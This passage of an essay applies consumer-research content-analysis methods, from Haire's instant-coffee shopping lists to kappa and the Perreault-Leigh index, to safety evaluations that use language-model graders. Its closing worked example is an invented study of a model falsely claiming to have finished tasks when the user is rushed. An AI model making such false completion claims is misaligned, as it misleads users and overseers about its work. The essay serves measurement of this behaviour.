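| A spendthrift | 0% | 12% |
| A good wife | 16% | 4% |
| Not a good wife | 0% | 16% |

Haire concluded that instant coffee had a bad image because it saved work, and at the time people disapproved of housewives who avoided work.

Safety evaluators can use the same design by changing one detail of a prompt, keeping everything else the same, and having one grader score both sets of responses. A constant bias in the grader then has little effect on the comparison. If a grader scores every response 2 points too low, the difference between the two averages stays the same, as long as no score hits the bottom of the scale.

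With yes/no codes, a constant bias shrinks the difference between two groups but doesn't reverse it. If Haire had recognised only 80% of the descriptions that called the shopper lazy, and had wrongly marked 5% of the others, he would have reported true shares of 4% and 48% as 8% and 41%.

The bias does have to be the same for both groups. Suppose that 20% of the descriptions in each group called the shopper lazy, but the coder expected Nescafé buyers to be lazy. The coder wrongly marked 25% of the other descriptions in that group as calling her lazy, and only 5% in the Maxwell House group. If the coder made no other mistakes, the reported shares would be 40% and 24%, even though the true shares are equal.

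### Later shopping lists

The difference between the two shoppers had mostly disappeared by the late 1960s. Sheth repeated the study in 1966 and 1967 and found a significant difference only for laziness, and it was much smaller than Haire's. Webster and von Pechmann found no significant differences in 1968. Arndt compared 19 characteristics in Norway in 1971 and found a significant difference on one, about what chance would produce.

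Haire's original result was probably not a fluke. Twenty-four women called one shopper lazy and only 2 said so of the other, and a 1957 study that used direct questions found similar attitudes, except on thrift. Convenience foods probably became respectable later.

In 1968, people described both shoppers more negatively than in 1950, perhaps because some items on the list looked old-fashioned by then. Webster and von Pechmann could still compare the two shoppers because they had tested both lists again. If they had compared new Nescafé descriptions with Haire's old Maxwell House ones, part of the difference would have come from this overall shift. A developer runs the same risk by comparing a new model's scores with its predecessor's published scores instead of regrading the predecessor alongside it.

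A matched comparison also can't separate the effects of two things that change together. Haire's lists differed in both the type and the brand of coffee, so some of the women may have been reacting to Nescafé's image rather than to instant coffee.

The hardest problem is that the effect of one item can depend on the others. In a second experiment, Haire added a pie mix to some lists. Another convenience food should not have improved the Nescafé buyer's reputation, but the share of women who called her lazy fell from 62% to 40%. Only 20 women saw that list, so the drop could be due to chance. In 1968 Hill replaced the baking powder on Haire's Nescafé list with salt, and the descriptions of the shopper became more negative.

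Anderson tested this with 60 married women. Some saw a list of appealing foods such as chicken, fresh grapes and eggs, and others saw a list of unappealing ones such as pigs' feet, anchovies and canned macaroni. Each woman rated two shoppers, one who had bought sirloin steak and one who had bought beef kidneys. With the appealing list, the shopper who bought kidneys seemed thriftier, more industrious and fonder of cooking. With the unappealing list, the two shoppers did not differ significantly on any of these traits. The women gave their ratings on numerical scales, so no coder could have caused the pattern.

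Anderson (1978), in *The Validity of Haire's Shopping List Projective Techniques*, concluded that the shopping list method may not validly measure what people think of a product's users. That seems right for a single list. A researcher who swaps the same product into many lists can estimate its average effect and how much that effect varies. Similarly, an evaluator who tests a change to one sentence of a prompt should test it in many prompts.

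### Kassarjian's standards

Harold Kassarjian's 1977 guidelines for consumer research defined content analysis as objective, systematic and quantitative. Researchers who follow the guidelines draw a representative sample of texts, train coders in explicit rules, have them code independently, and report how well the coders agree. According to *Traditional, Interpretive, and Reception Based Content Analyses* (Ahuvia, 2001), these guidelines became the field's standard procedure.

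Many researchers did not follow Kassarjian's guidelines closely. Kolbe and Burnett (1991), in *Content-Analysis Research*, used them to examine 128 studies of consumer behaviour and found a general need for improvement. According to Lombard and colleagues, 31% of the studies reported no reliability figure, 32% used percent agreement and only 7% used Krippendorff's alpha. In 36%, the researchers gave only one overall figure for all their categories.

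An overall agreement figure, like the pooled kappa that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, can hide poor agreement on the hardest categories. The risk is high in a safety audit with dozens of dimensions, because most dimensions are irrelevant to most transcripts and raters easily agree on the irrelevant ones. Reporting agreement for each category prevents this, and the practice transfers unchanged to language-model graders.

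Reviews of other fields found similar gaps. Of 163 content analyses of news media, about 55% didn't make clear who had done the coding, and over 80% didn't mention training. In a review of 486 articles in a journalism journal, only 10% of those that reported reliability mentioned testing it on a random sample. The equivalent omissions for a language-model grader would be the model's version, its instructions or how the researchers chose the validation set.

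### Two calls are not two coders

Researchers use two coders to check whether the codes depend on the rules rather than on one person's habits. This works only if the coders' habits differ. Two calls to the same language model share that model's tendencies, so their agreement shows little more than how random the model's output is.

In 1990 Hughes and Garrett recommended generalizability theory to marketing researchers, after finding that 65% of the 68 articles they reviewed used percent agreement. The theory can show how much agreement depends on who the second coder is. Suppose the real differences between transcripts have a variance of 1, each grader's consistent bias for or against particular transcripts adds 0.4, and randomness between calls adds 0.1. Two calls to one grader share its biases, so their scores correlate at 1.4/1.5, or 0.93. The scores of two graders with unrelated biases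 correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67. The 0.93 doesn't measure whether anyone else would give the transcript the same score.

The requirement for independent coders should therefore include at least one human rater. Graders from different companies are better than repeated calls to one model, but they can still share errors. Kolbe and Burnett also question studies in which the researchers do the coding themselves, because this is weaker evidence that anyone else could apply the rules. The same doubt applies to a grader that helped write its rubric.

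Under some assumptions, agreement between raters can be used to estimate their accuracy. If two raters are equally accurate on yes/no codes and their errors are independent, 95% agreement implies that each is right 97.4% of the time (0.974² + 0.026² = 0.95). Raters who share errors agree more often at the same level of accuracy, so 97.4% would then be too high. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, describes more general methods and notes that they may give only an upper bound, depending on how the raters reach their judgements. With language-model graders, it is safest to treat the estimate as an upper bound.

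Blinding transfers more easily. A human coder may hear about the hypothesis from a colleague, but the evaluator can limit a language-model grader to the rubric and the transcript. The evaluator can also remove the tested model's name and any sentence that reveals the condition. The response may still reveal the condition, for example if the model has a recognisable style. To check, the evaluator can ask someone to guess the condition from the edited transcripts. If the guesses are much better than chance, the grader could be inferring the condition too.

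### Rubrics, examples and survey answers

Researchers pretest a codebook on a few texts to find rules that coders misunderstand. Pretesting is just as useful with a language-model grader, but the evaluator has to try the codebook on the model as well as on human coders. A confused coder can ask what a rule means, whereas a grader will usually return a verdict anyway. Instructions that help people may also not help a model. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, cite one study in which detailed definitions and examples improved models' coding, and another in which a full coding guide seemed to interfere with it.

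The texts for the pretest must be separate from those for the final reliability test. If researchers keep rewriting the rules until everyone agrees on 50 texts, agreement on those 50 will overstate agreement on new ones.

Training sets need more adaptation. Human coders practise on texts with known codes until they are good enough to start. Evaluators can include such texts as examples in a grader's prompt or use them to fine-tune the grader. Studies of open-ended survey answers offer some evidence on how much this helps.

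Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or wouldn't date someone from the other political party. The answers averaged 15 words. The researchers developed 15 codes, then coded every answer and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they coded an answer as conditional if the person would date a Republican "as long as they have common sense". Two master's students and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then coded the answers using the same codes.

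The most advanced models matched the researchers' codes better than the students did, and 200 coded examples improved the models' performance further. This is good evidence that a current model can apply a fairly subtle codebook. But the benchmark was the joint opinion of the two people who wrote the rules, so the result doesn't show that other researchers would have read the answers the same way.

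Von der Heyde and colleagues got less encouraging results with older models. Two survey researchers had independently sorted 5,072 answers from a German survey about why people take part in surveys into 22 categories, with a kappa of 0.91. GPT-4o, a small Llama model and Mistral NeMo coded the same answers, but only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on about 4,000 of them performed satisfactorily.

The two studies differ in their models, languages, codes and standards. Doing better than student assistants is easier than satisfying researchers whose own kappa is 0.91. An evaluator who reads that models code "better than humans" should therefore check who those humans were.

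In the German study, the models without fine-tuning were also much better at some categories than others, which changed how common different reasons for taking part appeared to be. Hudde and Taflinger checked for such effects by testing whether human and model codes led to the same conclusions about how people behaved in an experiment within the survey. Safety evaluators could similarly check whether their ranking of models changes when human codes replace the grader's on a shared sample.

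### Settling disagreements

In many studies, a more experienced person settles the cases on which two coders disagree, as a senior expert did in the German study. The method assumes that the third person knows more than the first two, or at least has different weaknesses. It therefore transfers well if a human expert settles disagreements between graders, or between a grader and a person, but it fails if the third opinion comes from another model that makes the same mistakes.

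If both coders misread a rule in the same way, they agree, and the expert who resolves disagreements never sees the error. Evaluators should therefore also send the expert a random sample of the cases where the coders agreed.

Ahuvia argues that independent coding is the wrong method for latent content, because coding rules can't anticipate every context and the most perceptive reading may come from experts who work together. Ahuvia proposes replacing the agreement coefficient with "public justifiability", in which researchers submit their texts and codes to reviewers, along with reasons for the less obvious decisions. If there are too many texts, they submit a random sample so they can't pick the clearest cases.

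The argument is somewhat persuasive for codes like "deceptive", where a sentence's meaning can depend on something said 20 messages earlier. But reviewers who find each code defensible may still not know whether another team would have reached the same total. A language model's written reasons are also weaker evidence than a scholar's, because a model can produce a plausible case for either verdict. Evaluators could combine both methods by reporting agreement and publishing a random sample of transcripts with their codes.

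### The Perreault-Leigh index

Perreault and Leigh thought that kappa was unsuitable for most marketing data, and in 1989 they proposed an alternative. Their index, I, is the share of items that a typical rater codes reliably. Two raters both code an item reliably with probability I², and in that case they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, with all k categories equally likely, so they agree 1/k of the time. Observed agreement, A, is therefore

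A = I² + (1 − I²)/k

and solving for I gives

I = √((A − 1/k) × k/(k − 1))

With 95% agreement on two categories, the index is √(0.45 × 2), or 0.95. The formula doesn't account for how common each category is, so the index is 0.95 for both the even set and the rare set of 1,000 outputs, whereas kappa was 0.90 for the even set and 0.26 for the rare one. A grader that labelled every output safe would agree with either rater on 96.5% of the rare set and get an index of 0.96.

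The problem is the assumption that an unsure rater is equally likely to pick any category. A rater who is unsure about a rare harm will probably say "safe". According to Lombard and colleagues, Perreault and Leigh thought kappa suited psychology, where researchers often know in advance roughly how common each category is, but not marketing, where they usually don't. Safety evaluators who study rare harms usually know that most outputs are safe, so this objection to kappa mostly doesn't apply to them.

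The index can mislead in two other ways. Adding categories that nobody uses raises it. At 80% agreement, it is 0.77 with two categories but 0.88 if eight unused ones are added. The square root in its formula also makes it look high beside other coefficients. Agreement of only 74.5% on yes/no codes gives an index of 0.70, a common minimum for exploratory research.

*The Perreault-Leigh Agreement Coefficient is Problematic* (2014) rejects the derivation, arguing that if two reliable judgements must always agree, they aren't independent, and the probability that both are reliable isn't I². This objection seems too strong. If each item has one correct code and "reliable" means finding it, two raters can find it independently and still agree. A more serious problem is that some items are harder than others for every rater, so one rater's success predicts the other's.

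### Counting the cost of errors

Cooil and Rust (1994), in *Reliability and Expected Loss*, start from the consequences of bad data. They define reliability as the "proportional reduction in loss":

reliability = (loss with useless ratings − loss with actual ratings) / (loss with useless ratings − loss with perfect ratings)

They show that this covers many familiar measures, including Cronbach's alpha and the coefficients of generalizability theory. For two raters and categorical codes, it equals the Perreault-Leigh index. In the example with 95% agreement, each rater is wrong 2.6% of the time under the index's assumptions, and a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The ratings therefore remove 47.4 of the 50 percentage points of loss, or 95%.

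This calculation treats all errors as equally bad and compares the raters with a coin toss. Neither choice suits a rare harm, but an evaluator can adapt the method by weighting errors differently and using another baseline. The earlier grader missed 10 of the 100 unsafe outputs among 10,000 and raised 495 false alarms. The obvious alternative, passing everything, would miss all 100.

If a missed unsafe output is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, passing everything does as much harm as 2,000 false alarms, and using the grader does as much as 20 × 10 + 495, or 695. The grader therefore reduces the harm by 65%. If the two errors are equally harmful, passing everything is better, as in Meehl and Rosen's comparison. The two options are equally good when a miss is 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Evaluators may not agree on exactly how harmful a miss is, but they can often agree on whether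 it is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### A worked example

In this invented study, a developer wants to know whether its model falsely claims more often to have finished a task when the user is in a hurry. The developer writes 5,000 tasks and runs each one twice, once with an added sentence saying the user needs the result in five minutes. The tasks cover ten kinds of work, from fixing code to booking travel, in case the sentence has more effect in some than in others.

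The developer chose 5,000 tasks to detect a rise in false claims from 1.5% to 2.5%. If the grader catches 90% of false claims in both versions, 5,000 tasks give the developer a better than 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The draft rubric tells raters to mark a response if it says that a step is finished or checked and the record shows otherwise. Two human raters and the grader try it on 60 transcripts from outside the main study. A problem that affects 5% of transcripts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. The raters disagree about whether to mark "this should work now", so the developer adds a rule that predictions don't count. They test the new rubric on another 60 transcripts. The developer then keeps the rubric, the grader's instructions and the grader's version unchanged for the rest of the study.

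The grader comes from another company and reads all 10,000 transcripts with the deadline sentence removed. To check the blinding, a colleague guesses the version of each of 200 edited transcripts. Someone who can't tell the versions apart would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time.

The grader flags 400 transcripts. The two coders independently read these and 1,500 transcripts that the grader passed, in random order and without seeing its verdicts. The developer chose 1,500 because, if the coders found no false claims among them, it could be 95% confident that at most about 0.2% of the passed transcripts contained one. At three minutes per transcript, each coder needs 95 hours. An expert settles the coders' disagreements and reads 100 of the transcripts on which they agreed, which is enough to reveal a common misreading of the rubric but not an occasional slip.

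| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged by the grader | 160 | 240 |
| Flags confirmed by people | 65 | 115 |
| Passed transcripts that people read | 750 | 750 |
| False claims among those | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated rate of false claims | 1.4% | 2.6% |

The last row adds the confirmed flags to the number of false claims the grader probably missed. For the version without a deadline, 1 in 750 of the 4,840 passed transcripts is about 6, and 65 + 6 is 1.4% of 5,000.

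The coders agreed on 360 of the 400 flagged transcripts, with a kappa of 0.80 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.86). With only 100 transcripts, the interval would have been twice as wide. The coders agreed on almost all the passed transcripts, but only because nearly all of those were fine. The developer therefore reports the counts for that set: both coders marked 2 transcripts, only one coder marked another 4, and the expert upheld one of those 4.

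The grader raised 95 false alarms without a deadline and 125 with one, so its bias was not quite constant. The raw difference of 1.6 percentage points is therefore larger than the deadline's effect. Confirmed false claims rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.5.

The main uncertainty is how many false claims the grader missed. The two samples of 750 are small enough that it could have missed about 36 without a deadline and only 2 with one. The totals would then be 101 and 117, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To rule this out, the developer should pay people to read more of the passed transcripts, because further calls to the grader wouldn't help.

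The developer publishes the rubric, the grader's version and instructions, the table, and the results for each kind of work. It also publishes a random sample of the coded transcripts, including some the grader passed, so outsiders can judge the codes. It keeps all 1,900 human-coded transcripts and will run them through the next version of the grader before using it.
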